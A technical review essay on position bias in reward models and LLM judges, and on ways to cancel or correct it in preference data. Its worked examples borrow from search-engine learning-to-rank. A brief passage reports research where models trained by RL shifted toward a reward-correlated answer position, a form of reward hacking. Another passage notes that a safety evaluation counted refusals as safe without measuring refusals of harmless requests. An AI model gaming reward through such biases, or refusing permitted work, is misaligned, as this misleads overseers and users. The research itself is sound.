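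### Position bias inside reward models

A reward model can also have an order bias that may be unrelated to the order in which annotators saw the responses. The most direct kind occurs in models that read two responses together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several such models with the responses in their original order and with every pair reversed. On one instruction-following test, RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other, for an average of 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

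Training such a model can create the bias even if the labels are perfect. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) notes that if the training examples always list the chosen response first, the model can reduce the usual training loss by favouring whichever response comes first. The researchers therefore randomised the order. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) points to another source of the bias, the pretrained language model from which the reward model starts.

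Further training can change the bias. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a reward model for creative writing at first tended to score the second response higher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first about 60% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's preference became evenly split on average, but it still varied as much as before from batch to batch until the researchers added a correction for position.

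Ordinary reward models score one response at a time, but they can still be affected by the order of options within a prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, including the one that led a widely used benchmark. They had each model score the answers to multiple-choice questions separately, and counted it as correct on a question if the right answer scored highest. Then they moved the right answer to a different place in the prompt's list of options and repeated the test. A model that judged only content would be equally accurate wherever the right answer appeared.

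None of the five was. In one version, the prompt listed the options in a sentence ("The answer is either …"). The table shows how much accuracy on the same questions differed when the right answer was listed first rather than last.

| Reward model | School math | General knowledge (MMLU) | Option it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 37.2 points | 19.1 points | Last |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 points | 1.8 points | First |
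| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 points | 3.1 points | First |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 points | 2.1 points | First |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 points | 3.3 points | First |

The newer models were nearly unaffected on the knowledge questions but sometimes strongly affected on the math problems. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. They argue that the bias still matters because reinforcement learning could pass it on to a policy, which might then favour the first option a user mentions.

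The researchers could remove part of the bias by finding and deleting the directions along which a model's internal activations differed when the right answer was in different positions. On multiple-choice versions of the math problems, this cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. Two of the Skywork models barely changed, so their bias doesn't lie mainly along those directions.

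The bias in these results may not come from annotators who favoured the first response on their screens. Fein and colleagues moved an option within the prompt, which the reward model takes as input, but a response's position on an annotator's screen isn't part of that input. The researchers didn't trace the bias to its source, though the starting language model seems to matter a good deal. The three Skywork models in the table went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their gaps on the math problems range from 4.4 to 24.3 points.

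Showing a causal link would take a controlled experiment. A researcher could train two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs, giving one labels with a known position bias, and run Fein and colleagues' test on both. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) comes close to this design, though it studies language models under reinforcement learning rather than reward models. During training, the answer's position was correlated with the reward. Many models shifted quickly towards option A, even on test questions without that correlation. The base models' biases did not explain the shift, and its speed and strength varied between models and between repeated runs.

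## Collecting comparisons so that order effects cancel

A developer who controls the interface can easily randomize the position of each response. Over many comparisons, this keeps position bias from favouring any model or style of answer. Randomizing doesn't make annotators read more carefully, so position bias still shrinks the measured differences between good and bad responses.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomizes the order of the two responses whenever an LLM judge supplies a reward during training. For a judge as sensitive to order as RRM-7B, this turns a systematic error into a random one, but the judge's average accuracy stays barely above chance.

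### Balanced orders and recorded slots

Assigning slots by coin toss leaves some imbalance. In 100 comparisons between two equally good systems, the number of times system A gets the favoured slot typically differs from 50 by about 5. If the system in that slot wins 82% of comparisons between equals, an excess of 5 raises A's win rate by 0.05 × 0.64 = 3.2 percentage points. Exact counterbalancing, with each system in the favoured slot 50 times, removes this error and reduces the standard error of A's win rate from 5.0 points to 3.8.

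A developer also has to balance the slots within each kind of prompt. One way is to work in small blocks, for example by taking ten coding prompts and putting the new model first on five chosen at random. A reward model learns from features such as length and lists, and nobody can name all of them in advance. The random choice balances the unnamed features too, apart from chance differences.

Storing each response's slot with the label lets the developer measure the position bias, check that the randomisation worked, and adjust for chance imbalance in the analysis. In a large sample, this adjustment recovers nearly all the precision that exact counterbalancing would have given. The stored slot has to be the one the annotator saw, not one from a later shuffle.

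### FairPairs and interleaving

A search engine can't shuffle its results freely without making them worse for users. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, designed FairPairs, which moves no result by more than one rank. For each search, the engine tosses a coin to decide whether to pair ranks 1–2, 3–4 and so on, or ranks 2–3, 4–5 and so on. It then swaps the results in each pair with probability one half. When a user clicks on the lower result of a pair, the engine records a vote for it over the one above. It records no vote for a click on the upper result, since users mostly read downwards and may not have seen the result below.

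Suppose a search engine ranks result B third and a better result, A, fourth. Users look at the third result in 60% of searches and at the fourth in 40%. A seems relevant to 15% of the people who look at it, and B to 10%. Without any swapping, B gets clicks in 0.6 × 0.10 = 6% of searches and A in 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%, so they look equally good in the click log.

Now the engine runs FairPairs for 2,000 searches. About 1,000 of them pair A with B, and each result is the lower one in about 500. From the lower position,

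votes for A = 500 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 30, and

votes for B = 500 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 20.

A wins because both sets of votes come from rank 4, where the disadvantage is the same for both results.

Radlinski and Joachims prove that the result with the higher click rate when shown in the lower position is more relevant, given two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. This fails when users skip a paper because they have already read it. The second is that improving the lower result raises its click rate by more than the same improvement to the result above it would. The proof covers only the direction of the preference, so a vote of 30 to 20 for one result need not mean that it is one and a half times as relevant as the other.

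They tested the method for about three months on a search engine for about 350,000 scientific papers, with 44,399 queries from users who didn't know about the experiment. They had no relevance judgments, so they sometimes swapped one of the top eight results with the fiftieth, which they assumed was worse. Users clicked on the lower result of a pair less often when it was the one originally ranked fiftieth, as the method requires. A poor result in the upper position also slightly reduced clicks on the result below it, perhaps because some users gave up. The lower result's own quality affected those clicks much more, so the second assumption held.

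With only two responses on the screen, FairPairs orders them by coin toss and compares how often each wins from the bottom slot. In Copilot Arena's published data, for example, when programmers accepted a completion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 23.4% of the time when its completion was in the bottom slot, and its opponents won 13.3% of the time when theirs was. For Gemini Flash, the figures were 12.8% and 15.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore better than its typical opponent, and Gemini Flash was slightly worse. Because every vote has one winner, averaging each model's win rate over both slots gives the same answer.

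The counting rule affects the training data. Suppose attentive readers prefer A 73% of the time, position alone decides 64% of judgments in favour of the top slot, and each response appears in each slot equally often. A then wins 0.36 × 0.73 = 26% of the comparisons where it is in the bottom slot, and B wins 0.36 × 0.27 = 10% of those where it is. A developer who keeps only the bottom-slot wins finds A ahead in 73% of them, the same share as among attentive readers, because every judgment decided by position went to the top slot. However, this rule keeps only 18% of the comparisons.

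This works only if raters favor the top slot because they skip the reading. If the slot instead adds 1.5 to a response's log-odds of winning, A wins 83% of the comparisons that remain, which overstates its lead.

Interleaving, another method from search, tests which of two ranking systems is better. In one common version, the systems take turns adding their best remaining result to a shared list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. Say system X ranks the results a, b, c and system Y ranks them b, d, a. X wins the first toss and adds a, then Y adds b. Y wins the second toss and adds d, then X adds c. If the user clicks on b and d, Y gets two credits. The tosses give both systems the same chance of the higher places, so rank favours neither on average.

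An editor that offers several short completions could interleave them from two systems, but two finished essays can't be mixed into one list. Interleaving also credits systems rather than particular responses, so it is better suited to a leaderboard than to training a reward model.

### Combining two verdicts from a judge

An LLM judge has no memory of its previous prompt, so a developer can give it the same comparison in both orders. Deciding what to store when the verdicts differ is harder.

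Lee and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.92 when A comes first and 0.38 when it comes second, they store 0.65 and train the reward model to reproduce that probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict that is the same in both orders and recording a tie otherwise. A developer can also discard the pair when the verdicts differ.

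Averages and ties lead to the same scores over many pairs, provided that a tie counts as half a win for each response. Both leave the shrinkage that random slots leave. Discarding has the opposite effect. Let a be the probability that A wins when it comes first and b the probability when it comes second. If the verdicts vary independently, A wins both with probability ab and B wins both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). In the offset model, A's log-odds among the pairs that remain are

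ln(a/(1 − a)) + ln(b/(1 − b)) = (q + δ) + (q − δ) = 2q.

The offset cancels, but every difference in score doubles. The table gives the results for an offset of 1.

| True difference | Fitted after averaging, or with ties as half wins | Fitted after discarding | Pairs kept out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 6 | 87 |

If a dataset contains equal numbers of all three kinds, discarding reduces the closest pairs from 33% of the data to 23% and raises the easiest to 49%. The reward model is then trained largely on pairs with an obvious winner, although it will have to distinguish between similar responses during reinforcement learning. If the judge always gives the same verdict when shown the same pair in the same order, discarding removes exactly the pairs whose scores differ by less than the offset.

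By the same formula, judges that report probabilities should be averaged in log-odds rather than in probabilities. Half the sum of the two log-odds is q, so this average removes an offset without shrinking or doubling q. In Lee and colleagues' format, 0.92 and 0.38 would average to about 0.73 instead of 0.65. This works only if the judge's probabilities are meaningful and the bias is an offset.

Discarding comparisons whose verdict changes when the order is swapped can remove a great deal of data. In *LLMAdBench*, swapping the responses changed 31.4% of verdicts on average across eight judges, and 24.4% for the most consistent judge. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five models that compare edited images. Swapping the images reversed up to 60.9% of decisions, whereas asking again in the same order reversed only 1.0–10.5%.

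Dropping pairs whose verdict changes with the order discards poor labels. *Will the Judge Flip?* compared four small judges with the reference answers in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. On the pairs where the verdict changed, the judges' first answer was right 47–51% of the time, no better than chance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) offers some support for dropping doubtful labels. It removed pairs whose label conflicted with a separate reward model's scores, and DPO training then gave better results on almost all benchmarks. It didn't select pairs by swapping their order, though, and its filter can also remove easy pairs with wrong labels.

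Inconsistent pairs may be the ones most worth keeping. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, with a limited budget, it was better to annotate pairs with a small predicted difference in reward. Its labels came from a simulated annotator, so it avoided the main difficulty with close pairs, which is that people and models often judge them badly. Still, the finding is a reason to send inconsistent pairs to a stronger judge or a person before discarding them.

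A label can be wrong even when both orders give the same winner. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, the four judges' verdicts matched the reference on only 60–69% of the pairs where they kept the same winner. Discarding the pairs where the winner changed would therefore have left a set in which at least three in ten labels were wrong.

### Training judges to ignore order

Some developers try to remove the bias from the judge itself. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification and then name the better response. They added a copy of each training example with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. The judge scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 86.8 without the copies. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons (76.1 to 82.2), while the score for reasoning fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute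 the improvement to weaker position bias, but they didn't report how often verdicts changed after a swap, and the extra training examples may also have helped. Swapped copies can't help an ordinary reward model, because it scores each response alone. Their best model of that kind scored 94.1.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs, each made of a good response and a deliberately worse one. They rewarded one version of the judge only if it picked the better response in both orders. They also trained a judge that scores each response separately, which can't change its verdict after a swap but can give both responses the same score. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness, a set of questions with known answers. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from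 100%.

| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changed, or scores tied | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, reward for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| Separate scores | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |

Training on both orders barely changed anything. Rewarding consistency cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order by 8 points, but about 3 of those points became answers that were wrong in both orders, and accuracy in a single order didn't rise. The judge with separate scores looks far better if only the pairs it got right in both orders count. But if a changed verdict or a tie counts as half right, it scores 58.5% and the consistency-trained judge 58.3%. The judge with separate scores picked the same winner in both orders more often, so it was also wrong in both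 orders more often.

The reward model in *Writing-Zero* began with examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave Claude 1,000 pairs of creative texts in both orders and kept only the 500 on which it agreed with the known preference both times. During reinforcement learning, they also gave more weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the model preferred less often in the current batch. If the model prefers the first text in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for the first text gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and a correct verdict for the second gets 60/50 = 1.2. The model's average preference evened out even without the weights, which only made it steadier. The researchers didn't report how often individual verdicts changed when the texts were swapped.

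Consistency is harder when a judge ranks a whole list of responses and the developer keeps the top one as "chosen" and the bottom one as "rejected". *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared the pairs that a small model, Qwen3-4B, selected from the same responses in different orders. On RewardBench 2, two orders gave different pairs 76% of the time before training and 36% after training for consistent rankings, the most effective method tested. On a set of knowledge questions, the figures were 93% and 82%. These rates aren't comparable with those from ordinary swap tests, because a list offers many more possible pairs than two responses do.

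### A second judgment or a new pair

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments per pair, so a fixed annotation budget covers half as many pairs. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes the same kind of choice for ordinary labels, where a budget of 12,000 annotations can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times.

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two similar systems is better and uses an LLM judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In a share f of the pairs, the order of the responses determines the judge's choice, always in favour of the same slot. The table shows how many judgments the developer needs for every one that an unbiased judge would need.

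| Share decided by order (f) | One random order, slot ignored: 1/(1 − f)² | One random order, slot recorded: (1 + f)/(1 − f) | Both orders, averaged: 2/(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 64% | 7.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

If the developer ignores which slot each response appeared in, judging a pair again with the order swapped is more useful than judging a new pair only when order determines the judgment on more than half of the pairs. If the developer records the slot, a new pair is always more useful, unless order favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on an equal number of others. In that case no single correction fits both groups, so recording the slot doesn't help and the threshold is again one half.

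However, each new pair requires someone to find a prompt and generate two responses. If that takes as much work as two judgments, judging a pair in the second order as well becomes worthwhile once f exceeds a quarter with the slot ignored, or a third with it recorded. Many of the judges tested so far are in that range. This calculation applies to comparing two systems. A reward model also benefits from the variety of new pairs, which shifts the balance back towards collecting them.

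That benefit depends on the quality of the pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller set produced almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The experiment varied the quality of both selection and labels, so it doesn't show that swapping the order of the responses was the best way to check the pairs.

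A developer could also collect a second judgment only for pairs whose verdicts the activation-based classifiers from *Will the Judge Flip?* mark as likely to change. Given one pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier rated the first as riskier 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 62% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers didn't measure how many judgments this would save. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models.

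A second judgment costs more from a person than from a language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so repeating 5,000 pairs would cost $500 to $3,500. Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a language model are more than ten times cheaper. A person's second judgment is also harder to interpret, because the annotator may remember their first answer. Waiting a few days and hiding the repeat among new pairs should make this less likely, but the annotator's standards may change in the meantime.

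Showing each order to different people avoids the problem of memory, and with random assignment their differences in taste average out over many pairs. This requires no extra judgments when a project already collects several per pair, as HelpSteer2-Preference did with three to five. With four annotators, two can see each order, but keeping only the three judgments that agree most closely, as Wang and colleagues did, would leave two from one order and one from the other, restoring part of the imbalance.

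## Correcting feedback that has already been collected

A developer who already has a set of comparisons can't balance the slots, but can still correct for position by changing the labels or the model that learns from them. Search engines have done this with old click logs for about a decade, mostly by inverse propensity weighting. That method assumes that position hides some of the users' preferences, but in a forced comparison, position adds wins that reflect no preference.

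### Weighting clicks

In the position-based model, the click rate is e × r, where e is the probability that users examine the result and r the probability that it seems relevant. Inverse propensity weighting counts each click as 1/e clicks, so the average per search is

e × r × (1/e) = r.

In the FairPairs example, A was better than B, but both had a click rate of 6% because users looked at B's rank 60% of the time and at A's only 40%. Dividing 6% by 0.6 and by 0.4 gives their true values, 10% for B and 15% for A.

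*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) turned this idea into a way of training ranking software. The method needs examination probabilities only for the results that users clicked, since the others add nothing to the sum. It also works when queries don't repeat, because the software learns from the features of each clicked result. A correction for reward models must also work without repeated examples, because their training pairs rarely repeat.

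The correction makes the estimate noisier. The variance of one weighted click is

e × r × (1 − e × r) / e² = r/e − r².

If r is 0.4, the variance is 0.24 when every user looks at the result and 3.84 when one in ten does. In the second case, the search engine needs 16 times as many searches for an equally precise estimate, because the estimate relies on a few clicks that each count as ten.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, software that ignored position hardly improved with more clicks, since most of its error came from bias. Software trained on weighted clicks kept improving and approached the quality of software trained on complete relevance labels. However, ignoring position worked better when there were few clicks. The researchers also tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. To estimate the examination probabilities, they swapped the top result with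 a randomly chosen lower one for seven days. The smallest probability was about 0.12. Software trained on 21 days of weighted clicks significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

Clipping, a common way to reduce the noise, sets a minimum value for the examination probabilities. Take a result with e = 0.05 and r = 0.4. With a minimum of 0.1, each click counts as 10 instead of 20. The variance falls from 7.84 to 1.96, but the estimate becomes biased, with its average falling from 0.4 to 0.2. In the simulations, overestimating how often users looked at low-ranked results was fairly harmless, while underestimating it could do real damage.

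Doubly robust estimation recovers some of what clipping loses. It starts from a model's prediction of relevance, m, and uses the clicks only to correct that prediction:

estimate = m + (click − e × m) / max(e, floor).

If the model predicts 0.3 for the same result, the average estimate is 0.3 + (0.02 − 0.015)/0.1 = 0.35, which is much closer to 0.4 than the estimate from clipping alone. The variance is still 1.96. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) adapted the method to clicks. In simulations with five results per page, the adapted method needed fewer than a million searches to match inverse weighting with a billion.

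The method is less robust than its name implies, because it still needs correct values for the position bias. A good prediction of relevance can make up only for clipping or for errors in how often each result appeared at each rank. Oosterhuis also generated the clicks from the same click model that the estimator assumes. If a result always appears at the same rank and clipping has no effect, the predicted relevance m cancels out, leaving only ordinary weighting.

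### Why weights can't remove false wins

Dividing by a fixed number fails for comparisons because the right divisor depends on how often attentive readers prefer the response. In the share model with d = 0.64, the value that fits Copilot Arena's early data, a response that attentive readers prefer with probability p wins 0.64 + 0.36p of its comparisons in the top slot. If p = 0.5, it wins 82% of them, and dividing by 1.64 recovers p. If p = 0.73, it wins 90%, and the right divisor is 1.24. If p = 0, it still wins 64%, and no divisor can reduce that to zero.

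Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove the corresponding result for trust bias in search. Weighting should give equally relevant results the same weighted click rate at every rank. A fixed weight for each rank can achieve this only if the ratio between the click rates at any two ranks stays the same as relevance changes. Under trust bias, that ratio almost always varies with relevance, and skipped reading has the same effect in comparisons. With d = 0.64, a response wins 4.6 times as often in the top slot as in the bottom slot when p = 0.5, but 3.4 times as often when p = 0.73.

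A developer might still try weighting each win by the inverse of how often its slot wins, so that a win from the top slot counts as 1/0.82 and a win from the bottom as 1/0.18. If each response appears equally often in both slots and p is 0.73, A's share of the weighted wins is 64%, which is better than the 58% in the raw data but well short of 73%.

Inverse weighting can fix a different problem, uneven placement. In the earlier example, A won 56.4% of comparisons with an equally good system because it had the favoured slot 60% of the time. If the developer weights the comparisons with A in the favoured slot by 1/0.6 and the rest by 1/0.4, A's share returns to 50%. The weights recreate the data that balanced slots would have produced, so the differences between good and bad responses stay shrunken. To use this method, the developer needs a record of which slot each response was in and some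 comparisons in each order for every kind of response.

### Subtracting the false wins

Under trust bias, the click rate is α + β × relevance. To recover the relevance, Vardasbi and colleagues replace each click or missing click with

(label − α) / β.

(Their paper uses the two letters the other way round.) They call this an affine correction, because it both shifts and rescales the labels.

In the share model, α is 0.64 in the top slot and 0 in the bottom one, and β is 0.36 in both. The corrected labels for response A are:

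| A's slot | Verdict | Original label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A wins | 1 | 1 |
| Top | A loses | 0 | −1.78 |
| Bottom | A wins | 1 | 2.78 |
| Bottom | A loses | 0 | 0 |

A loss from the top slot counts so heavily because the slot usually protects a response from losing. To check the average for p = 0.73, note that A wins 90.28% of its comparisons in the top slot and 26.28% in the bottom slot:

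top: 0.9028 × 1 + 0.0972 × (−1.78) ≈ 0.73, and

bottom: 0.2628 × 2.78 ≈ 0.73.

The corrected results for both slots match the preference of attentive readers, so the correction works even if A appeared more often in one slot than the other.

This correction also adds noise. For two equally good responses, the variance of a corrected label is 0.82 × 0.18 / 0.36² ≈ 1.14, compared with 0.25 for a label without position bias. The developer therefore needs 4.6 times as many comparisons for the same precision, which is the same multiple as for any method that records the slots and uses them well.

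On simulated clicks, Vardasbi and colleagues' correction beat inverse weighting in every setting with more than a million clicks, but did about as well or slightly worse with fewer. It also worked well when they had to estimate the bias from the same clicks. Estimating α accurately seemed to matter more than estimating β accurately, since multiplying every β by the same number doesn't change which ranking is best.

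Reward models make the noise harder to handle. In ordinary training, a label pushes two scores apart less and less as the model's predicted probability approaches it. A probability can never reach a label of −1.78 or 2.78, so each win from the bottom slot keeps pushing with a strength of at least 1.78, however far apart the scores already are. The pushes balance when there are many comparisons of similar responses, but with one comparison per pair, a large reward model could memorise the bottom-slot wins and give those pairs extreme scores. A developer could limit this by stopping training early or by capping the labels, though capping brings back some of the bias.

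The correction also depends on the share model being true. Suppose position instead adds an offset of 1.5 to the log-odds, which produces the same 82% for equally good responses. A response that is one point better should win 73% of the time, but with balanced slots the corrected labels average 92%. For a response three points better, they average 162%, which is impossible. An average above 100% is at least a sign that the developer has chosen the wrong model or too large a value of d.

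### A position term in the loss

A developer can avoid impossible labels by leaving the labels alone and adding position to the model that explains them. In the offset version, the loss for each pair becomes

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + s × δ),

where s is 1 if the chosen response was in the favoured slot and −1 if it was in the other. Training fits δ together with the scores. When the reward model later scores new responses, the developer drops δ and uses only r.

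In the share version, the model predicts that the response in the favoured slot wins with probability d + (1 − d)σ(its score − the other score), and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the actual verdict. Both versions change how much the model learns from each verdict. The table shows how strongly each verdict pushes on the gap between the two scores in the example from the first section, where the model currently scores the Rayleigh sentence 0.8 higher than the vague one.

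| Verdict on the Rayleigh sentence | Position ignored | Offset (δ = 1.5) | Share (d = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins from the top slot | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wins from the bottom slot | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Loses from the top slot | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Loses from the bottom slot | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In both versions, a win from the top slot is weak evidence, but they handle wins from the bottom slot differently. With an offset, a win from the bottom is surprising and causes a large change in the scores. In the share model, it shows only that the annotator read both responses, so it counts as much as an ordinary label. None of the pushes exceeds 1, which makes this approach easier to train with than the affine correction. But it relies on the Bradley–Terry formula to describe attentive readers, whereas the affine correction makes no assumption about where p comes from.

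Search companies have long used two-tower models in the same way, discarding the position network when they rank results. Researchers then noticed that these models learned worse rankings when the clicks came from a better search engine. The identification problem described earlier partly explains this, but *Unidentified and Confounded?* shows that errors can remain even when results move between ranks often enough to solve that problem.

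The paper proves that the old ranking doesn't affect the estimates if the model can describe users' clicks exactly and the data are enough to separate the effects of position and relevance. If the model can't describe clicks exactly, its errors may be related to where the engine placed each result, and fitting the model then shifts the estimated position effect to compensate. In simulations, this happened when a linear model was fitted to a nonlinear pattern of relevance, and when the engine had ranked results using 136 features but the new model had only 100. The estimates were slightly wrong even with random rankings and became worse as the rankings became less random. Ranking the best results last distorted the estimates as much as ranking them first.

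The same error could occur in comparisons. Suppose a new language model is better by half a point because it gets more facts right, but the reward model can't recognise correct facts. If the new model appears first in 80% of comparisons, the first slot wins

0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.378 = 57.3%

of the time without any position bias. The fit explains this with an offset of about 0.3, and the developer throws away real quality along with the position term. Weighting each comparison by the inverse probability of its order would bring the offset back to zero here. *Unidentified and Confounded?* tested such weights in its simulations, and they removed the extra error from uneven placement. They left the error that came from the model itself, and they didn't help when the engine always used the same order.

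Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *Correcting for Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, give another reason to distrust a plain position term. The old software chose each rank using the same features that the new model uses to judge relevance, so they argue that including the rank can distort what the model learns about those features. Their method first predicts each result's rank from its features, then gives the click model only the prediction error, which is the part of the rank that the features don't explain. In their experiments, this outperformed earlier corrections.

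It is unclear why this method should work in general. In an ordinary linear regression, the error in predicting the slot is uncorrelated with the features by construction, so adding it doesn't change their weights. Any gain must come from nonlinear models or from the extra terms that Islam and colleagues create by multiplying the error by the features. When slots are assigned randomly, the features can't predict them, so the prediction error is just the slot itself and the method becomes an ordinary position term.

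### Copies and accepted suggestions

Clicks are more like implicit feedback from chat products, such as copying an answer, than like forced comparisons. A user who likes an answer may read it and leave, so missing feedback is weak evidence about its quality.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training reward models on such data. They describe a copy as a product:

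copy = preference × action.

Preference is 1 if the user likes the response, and action is 1 if the user is inclined to give feedback on it. These two variables divide responses into four groups, and users copy only the responses for which both are 1. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply in a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

| Group | Likes the response | Inclined to act | Copies it |
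|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates whether the user likes a response, and the other estimates whether the user is inclined to act. Suppose they give a response probabilities of 60% and 50%. The chance that the user doesn't copy it is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the user doesn't copy it, the chance that they liked it but weren't inclined to act (the positive and passive group) is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. The two groups in which the user disliked it, one inclined to act and one not, get about 0.29 each. Training then treats the response as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates both networks and repeats the calculation. Google's researchers used a similar procedure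 to estimate examination and relevance together from email clicks.

Wang and colleagues compared reward models by R², the share of variation in the true labels that a model's scores account for. The naive method treats every uncopied response as disliked.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
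| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best other method tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two methods from search did little better than the naive method, and sometimes did worse. The researchers had adapted them by treating uncopied responses as disliked, which introduces the error that ImplicitRM avoids. The strongest competing methods came from research on learning with unlabelled or wrongly labelled examples. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when few liked responses were copied. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher when one in ten liked responses was copied and about 0.10 higher when nine in ten were.

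The team then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content, to train two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, was 83.8% with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best competitor and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. The order was the same on the other two safety tests and for the second model. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The tests didn't measure whether the trained models also refused harmless requests.

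Wang and colleagues simulated all the copying in these experiments, using datasets of explicit ratings that they split into liked and disliked. The chance that a user acted depended on whether they liked the response, although the method's derivation assumes that the two are unrelated for any given response. Random masking then decided which liked responses were recorded as copied. The simulated users were therefore no more likely to copy a good factual answer than a good joke, even though such a difference was the main reason for developing the method.

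With real data, the method would also have to separate preference from action, which may not be possible from copies alone. Both networks take the same response as input, and the copy rate determines only the product of their outputs. If 30% of users copy a response, it may be that 60% like it and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the group probabilities are already correct, so it does not resolve this problem.

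ImplicitRM corrects for which users give feedback and on which responses, but it has no term for the order of two responses. A developer could add each response's position as an input to the action network but not to the preference network, since position affects whether a user reads a response but shouldn't affect how good it is. If positions were randomized, this would help separate whether a response was read from whether it was liked, though it still wouldn't distinguish text that people like from the kind of text that they copy.

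Treating accepted code completions like search clicks can be misleading. Programmers using Copilot Arena could ignore both completions, and they rejected nearly everything they saw. If they read the bottom completion only after rejecting the top one, they would still have read it almost every time. Its examination probability would be close to 1, and weighting its acceptances by the inverse of that probability would change almost nothing. Yet the bottom completion got only about 16 acceptances for every 100 that went to the top one, perhaps because the two were usually both good or both bad. A correction would need to model this correlation in quality as well as the probability that programmers read each completion.

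### Results on Baidu's search logs

Researchers have tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks, which follow the rules the corrections assume. A large test on real clicks gave much less encouraging results. The Chinese search company Baidu released a dataset of 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the experiments published with the data, four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position.

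Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that the original experiments were at fault. In those experiments, a random ordering of the results scored higher than every model, about a fifth of the documents were placeholders, and one method used position-bias values from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks. The researchers cleaned the data, tuned each method and repeated the comparison on about 1.8 million sessions.

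The position bias was strong, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results. Models that corrected for it always predicted clicks better than models that didn't, but their rankings agreed with the experts' ratings only slightly better, if at all, and sometimes worse. The choice of input features and basic training loss mattered far more than the correction. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, ranked results better than any of the models trained on clicks.

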